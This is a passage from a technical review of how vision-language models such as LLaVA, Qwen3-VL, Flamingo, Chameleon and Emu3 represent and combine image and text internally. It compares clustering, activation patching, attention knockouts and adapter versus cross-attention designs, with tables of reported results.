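A single distance between two clouds can hide places where they touch. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, looked for such places by dividing the vectors at a layer into 8,192 overlapping regions. They model a vector in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where μ_k is the region's centre, W_k holds the ten directions in which the region mainly stretches, z gives the position along them and ε is noise. Since a photograph has far more tokens than its caption, they sampled equal numbers of each. They call a region mixed if neither modality accounts for 80% or more of the vectors assigned to it.

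| Model | Mixed regions, early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

LLaVA mixes the modalities gradually, which agrees with the loss of pure clusters that Serra and colleagues saw in its late layers. Qwen3-VL mixes them early, partly separates them again and then remixes some of them near the output. Kachko and colleagues link the early mixing to DeepStack, which adds image features from several encoder depths to Qwen3-VL's first few layers, whereas LLaVA inserts image features only at the input. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and each profile is based on three layers. Even at their peaks, mixed regions make up less than 6% of the total. The mixed regions that Kachko and colleagues examined have coherent content.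 For example, one in LLaVA contains patches and words about rocket launches, and one in Qwen3-VL is about polar bears.

The more surprising result comes from LLaVA's layer 8, where there are no mixed regions at all. Kachko and colleagues moved token vectors part of the way towards a region's centre,

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

and had a judge score whether the output took up the region's concept and stayed fluent, on a scale from 0 to 2. Moving the image tokens of a plain grey picture towards a region made up mostly of image vectors gave a median score of 1.31. Moving them towards a region made up mostly of text gave 1.24. In the other direction, text tokens moved towards image regions scored 0.92. These are best cases, since the authors picked the best α for each region, but later layers evidently responded to a text vector at an image position. (*Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) also manipulates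 hidden states across modalities, in a mixture-of-experts model.)

Plain cosine similarity can miss this shared content. Kachko and colleagues matched photographs, pictures of written class names and ordinary text labels for 1,000 classes. In several middle-layer comparisons, matching by the cosine between whole vectors was correct less than 1% of the time, while matching by coordinates based on the regions was correct more than 27% of the time.

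*When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) measures how much of an image vector can be rebuilt from the text vectors in the same prompt. With about 30 text tokens in a space of 4,096 dimensions, chance would give 0.7%. The figure reached 20.9% by the last layer, so most of each image vector still couldn't be rebuilt from the text. When the image comes first, information passes only from image to text, so the increase comes from text vectors moving towards the image vectors, not from image vectors turning into text.

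### Different circuits for the same task

A model can represent the same meaning in images and text but use different mechanisms to process them. Models are usually better at counting the bananas in a written list than in a picture, and Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked whether they count the same way in both cases. They built matched text and image versions of five tasks (counting, arithmetic, spatial order, factual recall and sentiment) and ran them on three adapter models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

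For each version they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance. They estimated how much the answer would change if each component's activation came from a different prompt, ranked the components by this estimate, and kept the smallest set that preserved over 80% of the performance. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the components and the image circuits 15%.

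Nikankin and colleagues then split each circuit by position and compared the two modalities, with overlap rescaled so that random circuits score zero:

- At the data itself (the list or the picture), there was almost no overlap.
- At the question, which has the same wording in both versions, the overlap was 12%.
- At the last token, where the model produces its answer, it was 38%.

The low overlap at the question is odd, because the same words pass through the same network. But replacing the question or answer part of one circuit with its counterpart from the other modality largely preserved performance, so different components seem to perform equivalent functions in those parts. Replacing the data part this way worked no better than inserting random components.

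These results are compatible with the overlap in weights that Shukor and Cord found. Their pruned networks kept half or more of all weights, whereas a circuit contains only the components that matter most for one task. Two tasks can therefore depend on mostly the same weights and still differ in the few per cent of components that matter most.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that image vectors came to resemble the matching text mainly in later layers, after the model had already moved the relevant image information into the question tokens. So they ran each prompt twice, inserting the image vectors from a later layer of the first run into an earlier layer of the second. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. They searched for the best pair of layers, which inflates the gain somewhat, but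 the same procedure helped less on text prompts in about 79% of cases.

### Do late layers still read the image?

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) proposes that image tokens in adapter models are already rich in meaning when they enter the language model. The model barely changes them while it processes the text, and its late layers then retrieve relevant information from them. The paper mainly studies PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers and represents each image as 1,024 tokens.

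They first compared each image token's vector with the same token's vector one layer later. The cosine similarity was high throughout, and still about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a cosine of 0.91 corresponds to a turn of about 24 degrees, and four such turns in the same direction would leave a vector roughly at right angles to where it began.

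The patching experiment is more direct. The researchers gave the model an image and asked, "How many objects are in the image?" They saved the vectors from layers 2 to 4 and used them to replace the vectors at layers 15 to 17, either for the image tokens or for the text tokens. They measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The mean divergence was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. The pattern was the same in Qwen2-VL-2B (0.01 and 11.36) and PaliGemma2-10B (0.28 and 40.89).

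However, the comparison is uneven. The text patch covers every position after the image, including the last one, from which the model predicts the next word. Layer 17 is PaliGemma's final layer, so the output matrix receives a vector that has been through only a few layers. Almost any transformer would fail with this patch. The image patch doesn't change the last position, and the old image vectors can affect the answer only if text tokens attend to them in the two or three remaining layers.

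Another possible explanation is that the late layers have stopped using the image positions. If so, the divergence would stay small whatever vectors were put there, even those of a different photograph. Shanbhag and colleagues did not report that control, and their other results give mixed evidence. Patching early image vectors into the middle layers caused a larger shift, 0.89, which is expected if more of the remaining layers used them. But the last token's attention to the image peaked at layer 16, which counts against this explanation, although a high attention weight doesn't prove that the answer depends on it.

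Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models in ways that help to separate the two readings. When they combined image vectors from an earlier layer with text vectors from a later one, the captions kept almost exactly the same meaning, however far apart the layers were. Combining earlier text vectors with later image vectors steadily degraded the captions. They then deleted all image tokens after a chosen layer. One-token answers got worse only gradually as the cut moved earlier, but captions got much worse, and came close to normal only if the image tokens were kept into the late layers. The late layers therefore need the image to produce captions, but an earlier version of its vectors works about as well, which supports Shanbhag and colleagues' reading. For one-token answers, the alternative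 looks stronger.

The difference appears to arise because image information reaches the answer through the question tokens. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that a model could still partly describe a picture when its generated words had no access to the image tokens, but failed completely when the question tokens had none. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) traced this effect by layer in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In direct answers to counting questions about synthetic scenes, blocking the question's access to the image from about layer 44 onwards did not reduce accuracy, but starting the block at earlier layers did. On real photographs, the boundary was near layer 24. Blocking the answer's own access to the image made no difference at any layer.

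When the model answered step by step, however, cutting off the image at the start of the answer reduced accuracy. The drop became small only if the image was cut off after the model had written about 30 to 60 tokens. Replacing the stored image keys and values with those of another scene before the model had named the relevant colours shifted its answer towards that scene's count, so the model was still using the image positions at that stage.

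The answer to PaliGemma's question is a number, and the divergence is measured only on the next token, so the experiment tests the case in which late layers are least likely to need the image. The figure of 0.20 can't show by itself that image vectors are stable. Ghosh and colleagues' substitutions and the slow change that Shukor and Cord measured are better evidence for that. The alternative explanation, that late layers make little use of the image, wouldn't hold for every model. According to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), blocking access to an object's tokens in late layers hardly affects LLaVA, but in InternVL the largest drop comes from blocking access in middle to late layers.

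The language model changes image vectors only a little, but the changes are useful. In Nikankin and colleagues' experiment, moving image vectors from late layers into early ones raised accuracy, which would not have happened if the model had done nothing useful to them.

### How separable vectors can share meaning

A vector can hold its modality and its content in different directions. Suppose the dog patch is 3u + s and the word "dog" is 3v + s, where u marks images, v marks text, s stands for "dog", and all three have length 1 and are at right angles. The cosine between patch and word is then

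s·s / (3² + 1²) = 1/10

the same as the 0.1 that Shukor and Cord found in the residual stream. A probe that reads u or v identifies the modality every time. But a weight matrix that ignores u and v produces exactly the same output for the patch and the word. One that merely shrinks the two markers from 3 to 1.1 raises the cosine to about 0.45, and a probe would still be perfect.

Experiments that delete directions suggest that real models resemble this illustrative example. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) examines Qwen2-Audio, an adapter model for sound. Five directions specific to audio carried 97.6% of the variance in the adapter's output, and removing them lowered the language model's loss by 0.1%. Removing five directions aligned with text, which carried 1.8% of the variance, raised the loss by 1.0%. A distance or cosine computed on the adapter's output would therefore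 mostly reflect the audio directions, even though removing them did not hurt the language model's performance.

*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports a related split in image-text embedding models such as OpenCLIP. Directions at right angles to the main modality difference had a median effect of 0.071 on classification, while 95% of random directions had an effect below 0.0015. These right-angle directions carried almost no information about whether a vector came from an image or a text. However, the modality marker is more complicated than a single u or v, since images and text were still distinguishable in 21 of 23 tests after subtracting each modality's average.

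## What changes when images enter through cross-attention?

In a cross-attention model, an image has no tokens in the language model's residual stream, so any image information the model uses must be added to the vectors of the text tokens.

### How the gate works

ViLBERT and LXMERT already had cross-attention between text and image features, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) recounts. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, used it to connect images to a finished language model without changing any of that model's weights. They froze the language model and the image encoder and trained only the parts in between. The photograph of the dog then goes through these steps:

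1. The image encoder turns the photograph into a grid of features.
2. A small transformer, the Perceiver Resampler, condenses the grid into 64 vectors, however large the picture is.
3. At certain depths in the language model, a new layer computes a query from each text token, and keys and values from the 64 image vectors.
4. A gate scales the result, and the layer adds it to the text token's vector.
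5. A new feed-forward network, which has its own gate, processes the vector. The next frozen layer then continues as usual.

For a text token with vector h, and leaving out the division into attention heads, this is

h′ = h + tanh(α) · Σ_j a_j W_V v_j

h″ = h′ + tanh(β) · FFN(h′)

where v_j is an image vector, W_V is the matrix that produces its value, and a_j is the attention weight that the token gives it. Each new layer learns its own α and β, and both start at 0. Since tanh(0) is 0, the untrained model produces exactly the same output as the original language model.

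Starting α at zero also affects which parameters learn first. At α = 0, the derivative of the output with respect to α is the attention result, so α can change from the first update. Every derivative with respect to the attention weights contains the factor tanh(0), which is zero, so those weights start to learn only after the gate has opened slightly. When Alayrac and colleagues removed the gates from a 3-billion-parameter version, training became unstable and the model's overall score on five benchmarks fell from 70.7 to 66.5.

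### What the design separates

The language model's original weights never process an image vector. Flamingo also freezes these weights, so switching off its gates restores the original language model exactly, including its performance on text. An adapter model has no such switch once its developers have trained the language model on images.

Information passes only from the image to the text. The vector at "runs" can take in something about the dog, but the image vectors never receive anything from the text, even if the question comes before the picture. Each cross-attention layer applies its own key and value matrices to the same unchanged image vectors.

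Centroid distances, probes for modality and cluster homogeneity all need image and text vectors in one space, so they don't apply directly. Some models project image features to the same width as the text vectors, so one could compute a cosine between them, but it would mean little because no layer processes both with the same weights.

The gates are the easiest thing to measure. In the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo, which has cross-attention at each of its 24 layers, all the gates opened quickly during training, and the deeper ones tended to open further. Alayrac and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the size of the vectors before gating may also vary with depth. For example, a gate of 0.8 on an attention result of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.8, while a gate of 0.2 on a result of length 10 adds one of length 2. A fairer measure would compare the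 length of the added vector with the length of the text vector it is added to.

With only one cross-attention layer, placed in the middle of the network, the small Flamingo still scored 59.8 overall. Its captioning score was 71.5, compared with 86.5 for the full version. Much of the image information the language model uses can therefore pass through one layer. With a cross-attention layer at every fourth position, the overall score was 68.8.

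### Image content at text positions

Researchers can also look for the picture's content in the text vectors. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, pair a question about an image with the same question about a written caption, and save the vector of the last text token in each case. They then test whether the two sets of vectors have the same neighbours, using a measure called information imbalance:

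Δ = (2/N²) Σ r_i

To compute Δ, Palacios and colleagues find the nearest neighbour of each of N examples among the image prompts, and r_i is that neighbour's rank among the caption prompts. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. With 3,000 examples and an average rank of 150, Δ is 0.1, which indicates a close match. The measure works for both adapter and cross-attention models because it needs no image tokens. They applied it to six adapter models and to Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a cross-attention model from Meta. They report that image and caption prompts match best in the middle layers. A low Δ shows that the last token holds similar content in both cases, but not how the content got there.

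Flamingo depends on text vectors in the same way when it handles several images. Each text token can attend only to the image just before it, so information from earlier images has to reach the answer through the text in between. Alayrac and colleagues found that this restriction worked better than letting text attend to all previous images. Going from 4 to 32 worked examples in the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, from 63.1% to 67.6%. Some of that gain may come from the examples' wording, which would help even if the text vectors kept nothing from the earlier images.

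### Which layers and heads read the image

Llama-3.2-Vision-90B has a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer, and Meta did not update its language weights when training it on images. Palacios and colleagues tested the model with some of the cross-attention layers switched off. With only the cross-attention layers between positions 10 and 65 active, it reached 103.5% of the full model's performance, so removing the outer ones did no harm. With only the outer ones active, it reached 39.5%.

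The 39.5% figure probably overstates what the outer layers contribute, because a model can guess many answers without seeing the picture. On the four multiple-choice benchmarks, the outer layers alone kept 34% of the score. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, an adapter model in the same study, kept about 37% of its score on those four with no image. The result is also a reason not to treat Flamingo's large late gates as a sign of importance, although the two models differ in size and training.

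Within a layer, attention concentrates on a few parts of the image. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) added up the attention weights in the 11-billion-parameter version and found that the same image features drew most of the attention in layer after layer. This is less surprising given that the features don't change between layers, though each layer could have learned to attend to different ones.

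Work on individual attention heads has mostly used BLIP, an older and smaller model whose text encoder reads the image through cross-attention. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that later layers mattered for all tokens. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) object in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* that this study examined feed-forward layers in BLIP's decoder, whereas image and text meet in the cross-attention layers of the text encoder. They also object that it disrupted the image with random noise, which gives the model inputs unlike its training data. When they compared noise with realistic image changes, noise identified only the last feed-forward layers as important, while realistic changes identified the middle ones.

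For those realistic changes, they used pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They asked the model to choose between "puppy" and "goat", and patched activations from the puppy run into the goat run one component at a time. The effect of a component is

P′(puppy) − P*(puppy)

where P* is the probability in the goat run and P′ is the probability after patching. They repeated the test with object states and facial expressions, and looked for heads that had large effects across all the tasks.

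In BLIP, the important cross-attention heads had three roles: detecting the relevant object, suppressing it, and suppressing outliers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important heads only suppressed outliers. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads link words to things in the picture and that LLaVA's self-attention heads don't. The claim about cross-attention is well supported, but the claim about LLaVA seems too strong. LLaVA can answer questions about pictures, so some of its heads must move information from the image. That work could be spread over many heads with small individual effects, because LLaVA's heads also have to handle all the text, while BLIP's cross-attention heads can only read the image.

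Separate pathways don't necessarily make a model use the image less. Golovanevsky and colleagues cite a study by Frank and colleagues (2021) in which removing visual input affected ViLBERT, a cross-attention model, more than VisualBERT, which processes image and text in one sequence.

No study appears to have measured separation in cross-attention models and early-fusion models under one protocol. Golovanevsky and colleagues call LLaVA an early-fusion model, but it has a separate image encoder, so they are comparing two kinds of late fusion. Palacios and colleagues leave to future work the comparison with models trained on images and text from the start. Flamingo's architecture keeps image vectors apart more strictly than Chameleon's does, but we don't yet know how much the two models differ in where they combine image and text content.

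### Does it cost accuracy?

Two comparisons from 2024 held most other things equal. In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024), who were designing Hugging Face's Idefics2, connected the same kinds of pretrained models through cross-attention and through the adapter design, and averaged the scores on four benchmarks. With the language model and image encoder frozen, cross-attention scored 66.7 and the adapter design 60.3. When they adapted both pretrained networks with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, the adapter design rose to 69.5 and cross-attention to 67.3.

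The first result partly reflects capacity, since the cross-attention version had about 2 billion trainable parameters and the adapter version about 0.7 billion. But the reversal makes sense, because a frozen language model can't adjust to unfamiliar vectors in its sequence. The adapter alone has to make those vectors usable, whereas cross-attention adds new layers throughout the network that can help.

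Dai, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (*NVLM*, 2024) trained three models with the same 72-billion-parameter language model, image encoder and data: an adapter model, a cross-attention model and a hybrid of the two. All three receive a large picture as a small overview plus up to six detailed tiles. The hybrid puts the overview into the text sequence and reads the tiles through cross-attention.

| Test | Adapter | Cross-attention | Hybrid |
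|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (photographs) | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| MMMU, validation (college-level questions) | 59.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| MMMU, test | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 86.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 92.6 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Training speed, 34B versions (samples per second) | 28.8 | 50.6 | 36.2 |

Cross-attention scores almost ten points lower on documents than placing the image in the sequence, but about the same on photographs. A hybrid that adds the overview to the sequence recovers almost none of that loss, so the loss seems to come from how the model reads the detailed tiles. Dai and colleagues present the hybrid as the best at reasoning, but its lead on the MMMU validation questions disappears on the test questions.

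Dai and colleagues also tested the cross-attention model with its language model frozen during the final training stage, as in Flamingo. It scored 76.4 on DocVQA, against 82.9 with the language model trained, while its VQAv2 score stayed the same. In Flamingo, training the language model lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 62.7 because the model lost some of what it had learned from text. They avoided this by mixing high-quality text-only examples into the training data, and the average score on four text benchmarks rose by 2.5 points.

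### What later models chose

Most developers chose the adapter design. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) lists LLaVA, Qwen-VL, DeepSeek-VL, InternVL and several others that had adopted it by August 2024. Laurençon and colleagues chose it for Idefics2 because it had fewer parameters and scored higher once the pretrained networks could adapt. Meta's Llama 3 vision models were the main exception. They kept the language model frozen and so lost no performance on text, but according to Dai and colleagues the largest version needed about 100 billion extra parameters.

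In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) argue that much of cross-attention's poor reputation comes from older training data and methods. When they trained both designs the same way from a 2-billion-parameter text-only model, the difference shrank to a few per cent on most benchmarks. They also added cross-attention layers to a frozen Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an adapter model. The modified model kept most of its performance and beat earlier cross-attention models of up to 14 billion parameters, particularly on charts and documents. Their layers run alongside the language model's ordinary attention, whereas Nvidia's 72-billion-parameter model reads the image at only ten places in the network. That may explain some of the ten-point loss on documents, although neither paper tests this.

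The renewed interest comes mainly from live video, where an adapter model has to keep the tokens of every past frame in memory. In Böhle and colleagues' simulation of live captioning, cross-attention handled 6.8 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for token insertion, and used about a fifth of the memory. The cross-attention model can attend only to the latest frame. It retains some information about earlier frames through a marker token after each one, which takes in information from that frame through cross-attention and stays in the text sequence. Böhle and colleagues report surprisingly strong results on questions about whole videos, which suggests that a few text positions can hold a useful summary of an image. Serra and colleagues found that a marker after the image serves a similar purpose in Chameleon, although the model's design doesn't require it.

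Böhle and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the image vectors never change. They passed these vectors through the language model's feed-forward networks at every layer, as an adapter model does. Accuracy improved slightly, but memory use in training rose by about three quarters.

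## Do images and text stay apart in early-fusion token models?

Serra and colleagues found that image and text vectors never mix in Chameleon but partly mix in LLaVA, even though Chameleon handles image codes and words with one embedding table and one transformer. Other studies of models that share tokens or weights between images and text reached different conclusions, but they measured different things.

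### Separate clusters in Chameleon and Emu3

Serra and colleagues compared six model families. Chameleon (tested at 7 and 34 billion parameters) and Emu3 were trained on images and text from the start. These two models read and generate images as codes from a VQ-GAN, a tokenizer whose codes mostly capture local visual detail. The other four families began as language models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Pixtral-12B are adapter models that produce only text. Janus-1.3B and VILA-U-7B can also generate images. Janus has one image pathway for understanding and another for generation, while VILA-U converts text-aligned image features into discrete codes.

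The public versions of Emu3 specialise in either generating or understanding images, so the researchers fine-tuned the generation version on nearly 190,000 examples to do both. This fine-tuning may have affected its results.

The comparison of image and text vectors used 10,000 photographs with captions. Some prompts had the photograph first and others the captions, which reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of position for an effect of modality. In both Chameleon models, the median cosine between image and text vectors stayed below 0.10 at every layer. Emu3 and LLaVA both began at about 0.2, but Emu3's cosine fell to 0 in the last layers and LLaVA's rose to 0.5. Janus, Pixtral and VILA-U followed the same pattern as LLaVA.

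Low cosines are weak evidence by themselves, so the clusters matter more. In Chameleon and Emu3, no cluster mixed images and text at any layer. The researchers discarded clusters with fewer than 50 members, so tiny clusters can't explain this result.

LLaVA's late layers still keep most image and text tokens apart, even with a homogeneity of about 0.6. With equal numbers of image and text tokens, the score would be about 0.6 if every cluster were 92% one modality. This separation is consistent with the small share of mixed regions that Kachko and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5.

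### The end-of-image token as a channel

Image information must still reach the text. All of these models have a marker token at the end of the image, so the dog's identity can reach the words either directly from the image tokens or through this end-of-image token.

To find out which route the models use, Serra and colleagues gave them 10,000 photographs of animals, each followed by "This animal is a". They first measured how attention from the words was distributed across the image positions. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of this attention between layers 2 and 6, and at least 15% to 20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3, it received more than 30% to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, it received 10% to 20% in the first half of the network and less than 10% after that.

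However, attention can go to tokens that carry little information. In Chameleon's middle and late layers, the last image code before the end-of-image token received between 66% and 86% of the attention. Yet the neighbourhood overlap between this code's vector and the animal classes was near zero, so it carried almost no information about the animal. For the end-of-image token, the overlap rose above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and 0.25 in Emu3, and it stayed high in later layers.

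The ordinary image codes in Chameleon and Emu3 carried the animal's class in early layers but gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA, the image tokens' overlap stayed above 0.4 throughout, while the end-of-image token's overlap fell from 0.2 to below 0.1.

A plausible explanation is that training gives these positions different tasks. Chameleon learns to predict the next image code at each position inside a picture, and the colour of the neighbouring fur may help with that more than the word "dog". A word usually follows the end-of-image token, so a summary of the picture is useful there. LLaVA doesn't have to predict anything at its image positions, so they can keep the animal's identity until the model uses it to generate text.

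### Blocking and replacing the end-of-image token

Serra and colleagues then blocked each route in turn, stopping the words from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the other image positions. They used 2,000 examples per dataset. The caption columns below give CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, and the last column gives the neighbourhood overlap for animal classes at the model's output.

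| Model | Blocked for the text | VQAv2 questions | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | Animal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
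| LLaVA | nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Chameleon loses over 90% of its COCO captioning score when it cannot access the end-of-image token. Blocking direct access to 1,024 image codes instead lowers the score by less than half, and the model still identifies animals as well as before. Chameleon-34B depends even more on the end-of-image token for captioning, and its score falls from 0.47 to 0.01 without access to it.

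The evidence is more mixed for Emu3, which seems to draw on both the end-of-image token and the image tokens themselves. Blocking the end-of-image token roughly halves its captioning scores, but the model still answers many questions and recognises many animals. On VQAv2, blocking the image tokens does more damage than blocking the end-of-image token, contrary to the paper's statement that the end-of-image token matters more in both models.

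Some of the scores also include damage from the knockout itself. A model without access to the image should still get some VQAv2 questions right by always answering "yes", so the knockout must have disrupted LLaVA's ability to answer, since it scored 0.00. Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39 under the same knockout, even though their captioning scores fell to almost nothing. Chameleon's 0.40 on questions may therefore come largely from guessing, which makes captioning the better test.

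Blocking the last image code in Chameleon-7B serves as a useful control. It lowered the COCO score from 0.48 to 0.32, although the code's vector carried almost no information about the animal, so disruption probably explains much of that loss. Blocking the end-of-image token caused a far larger loss, even though that token received less attention than the last image code in most layers.

To test whether the end-of-image token is enough to change the answer, the researchers patched its vector from a photograph of one animal into a run on another. They used ten pairs of animals, such as a flamingo and a great grey owl, with 100 photographs of each. Chameleon then gave the inserted animal a higher probability than the pictured one in about 90% of cases, and Emu3 did so in about 75%. LLaVA's answers did not change. The effect appeared only when they patched layers after roughly the first third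 of the network, which suggests that the token has not yet collected the information in the earlier layers.

These percentages count how often the inserted animal becomes more likely than the original one, which is easier than making it the model's answer. But the full output distribution also moved close to the one for the inserted photograph, with a maximum overlap of 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. The null result for LLaVA shows only that this one position has little effect.

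The dependence is also easy to remove. The researchers fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while preventing them from using the end-of-image token. Afterwards, both models performed almost as well without access to the token as with it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not remove the dependence.

This result suggests that the image codes still contain enough information for the task and that a small change to the weights makes it directly available to the text tokens. A model with separate image and text clusters therefore doesn't have to rely on a single channel. The experiment measured performance but not distances, so the image and text vectors may or may not have moved closer together during fine-tuning.

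### Removing the direction that separates images from text

If the distance between image and text vectors were only a label, deleting it should do little harm when a prompt contains no image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested this. In Chameleon-7B, they subtracted the average embedding of the image codes from the average embedding of the words and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed this direction v from each token's vector h while the model worked on text-only puzzles:

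h′ = h − (h·v)v

Removing the direction at layer 5, where the effect was greatest, lowered accuracy at following written directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on Boolean expressions by 5.6. Removing any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect. In LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of similar design, removing the same direction lowered accuracy on the written-directions task by only 2.0 points.

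So the direction that separates the modalities also carries information that Chameleon uses for spatial reasoning. Chameleon is therefore more complicated than the earlier example of the dog patch and the word "dog", in which modality and content had separate directions. Deleting this direction to close the gap could make the model worse.

The direction varies between layers and between models. In Emu3, the direction from the embedding table had no useful effect, so Zhang and colleagues had to compute a new one at each layer. They also had to construct the direction differently for the larger Chameleon model.

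### Interwoven embeddings in LongCat-Next

*LongCat-Next* reports that image and text tokens share one space in its model, as its developers expected. The paper includes a t-SNE plot of 50,000 points from image and text tokens. The two kinds of points are interwoven in LongCat-Next. In the two adapter models, they are largely separate in Qwen2.5-VL and partly aligned in Qwen3.5. The plot does not identify the layer or include a numerical score.

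At least two explanations remain for the disagreement with Serra and colleagues. The models may differ, or the plot may show something that the cluster analysis doesn't measure. If the points are input embeddings, for example, they don't show whether images and text separate in later layers, as they do in Emu3. Even at the same layer, points that mix in a two-dimensional plot can come from vectors that a linear probe separates perfectly. Running the same clustering algorithm on every layer of LongCat-Next would help show which explanation is right.

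A real difference between the models is plausible, because their image codes are very different. LongCat-Next's tokenizer starts with the image encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, which learned from captions and questions about pictures. The encoder produces one vector for each 28-by-28-pixel region, and eight codes approximate that vector. Together, the eight codes can carry up to 112 bits, compared with 13 bits for a Chameleon code, which covers 16 by 16 pixels.

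The training objectives also differ. LongCat-Next's codes have to reproduce the encoder's features rather than the pixels. The developers train a 400-million-parameter decoder to turn the codes back into a picture only after freezing the encoder and codebooks. Such codes can contain nearly everything an adapter model receives. After training on about 4 billion tokens, a model using the codes scored 78.0 on document questions, compared with 88.2 for one using the original continuous features. After about 300 billion tokens, both scored 96.0.

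Semantic codes can also contain pixel information, though. The same report found that a small decoder could reconstruct pictures better from a randomly initialised image encoder than from a pretrained one. The residual stream keeps traces of the original pixels even when the network isn't trained to preserve them, so an encoder trained on language can also produce features that are good for reconstruction.

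### Better alignment in a less unified model

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TorchUMM*, compared three models that both understand and generate images. They ranked them by how much each shares between modalities and tasks:

- MMaDA shares the most. It treats all modalities as one token sequence and generates both text and images by diffusion, filling in masked tokens.
- Show-o2 has a shared token space but separate output modules for text and images.
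- OmniGen2 shares the least. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reads the prompt and passes instructions to a separate image generator.

One might expect MMaDA to have the closest match between images and text. To test this, the researchers took prompts that call for an answer in both words and pictures. They fed each model's own answer back into it, averaged the final-layer vectors over the text and over the image, and computed an alignment margin:

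margin = average cos(tᵢ, vᵢ) − average cos(tᵢ, vⱼ), with j ≠ i

where tᵢ is the text vector of answer i, vᵢ is its image vector, and vⱼ comes from a different answer. The margin is positive when an image is closer to its own text than to other texts. OmniGen2 scored 0.126, Show-o2 0.030 and MMaDA 0.019, the reverse of the expected order.

The margin measures whether matching content lies together, not whether the two modalities form separate clusters. In the earlier example, where the dog patch is 3u + s and the word "dog" is 3v + s, the matching pair has a cosine of 0.1, so the margin is 0.1 if mismatched pairs have a cosine of 0. That would be the second-highest score in this comparison, yet a probe could separate the modalities perfectly. For varied content, their centres would be about 1.34 apart on a sphere of radius 1.

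Two different findings involving Qwen2.5-VL can both be correct. OmniGen2, which relies on it to understand images, has the best alignment in Luo and colleagues' comparison, while *LongCat-Next* uses Qwen2.5-VL as its example of separate image and text clusters.

The margin also depends on how spread out a model's vectors are. If all image and text vectors had cosines of at least 0.95 with each other, the margin couldn't exceed 0.05, however well the pairs matched. The three scores are hard to compare without knowing each model's average cosine.

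Bad pictures may also explain part of the low margins, because each model generated its own images. One prompt asked how to draw a cartoon dog, step by step. The answers scored 0.79 for OmniGen2, 0.46 for Show-o2 and 0.29 for MMaDA. If a model's drawing barely resembles a dog, the image vector should be far from the text about drawing a dog, even in a perfectly shared space. Giving all three models the same photographs and captions would remove this problem.

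Luo and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't show that more sharing in the architecture caused the weaker alignment, because the models also differ in their starting language models, training data and methods of generation. The result is still evidence against assuming that more sharing brings closer representations.

### A mathematical argument for no gap

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap No More*, argue that a shared vocabulary should prevent a gap altogether, and they name Chameleon and Emu3 as examples of this type of model. They define the gap between two modalities A and B as

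Δ = ‖c_A − c_B‖ / √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/2)

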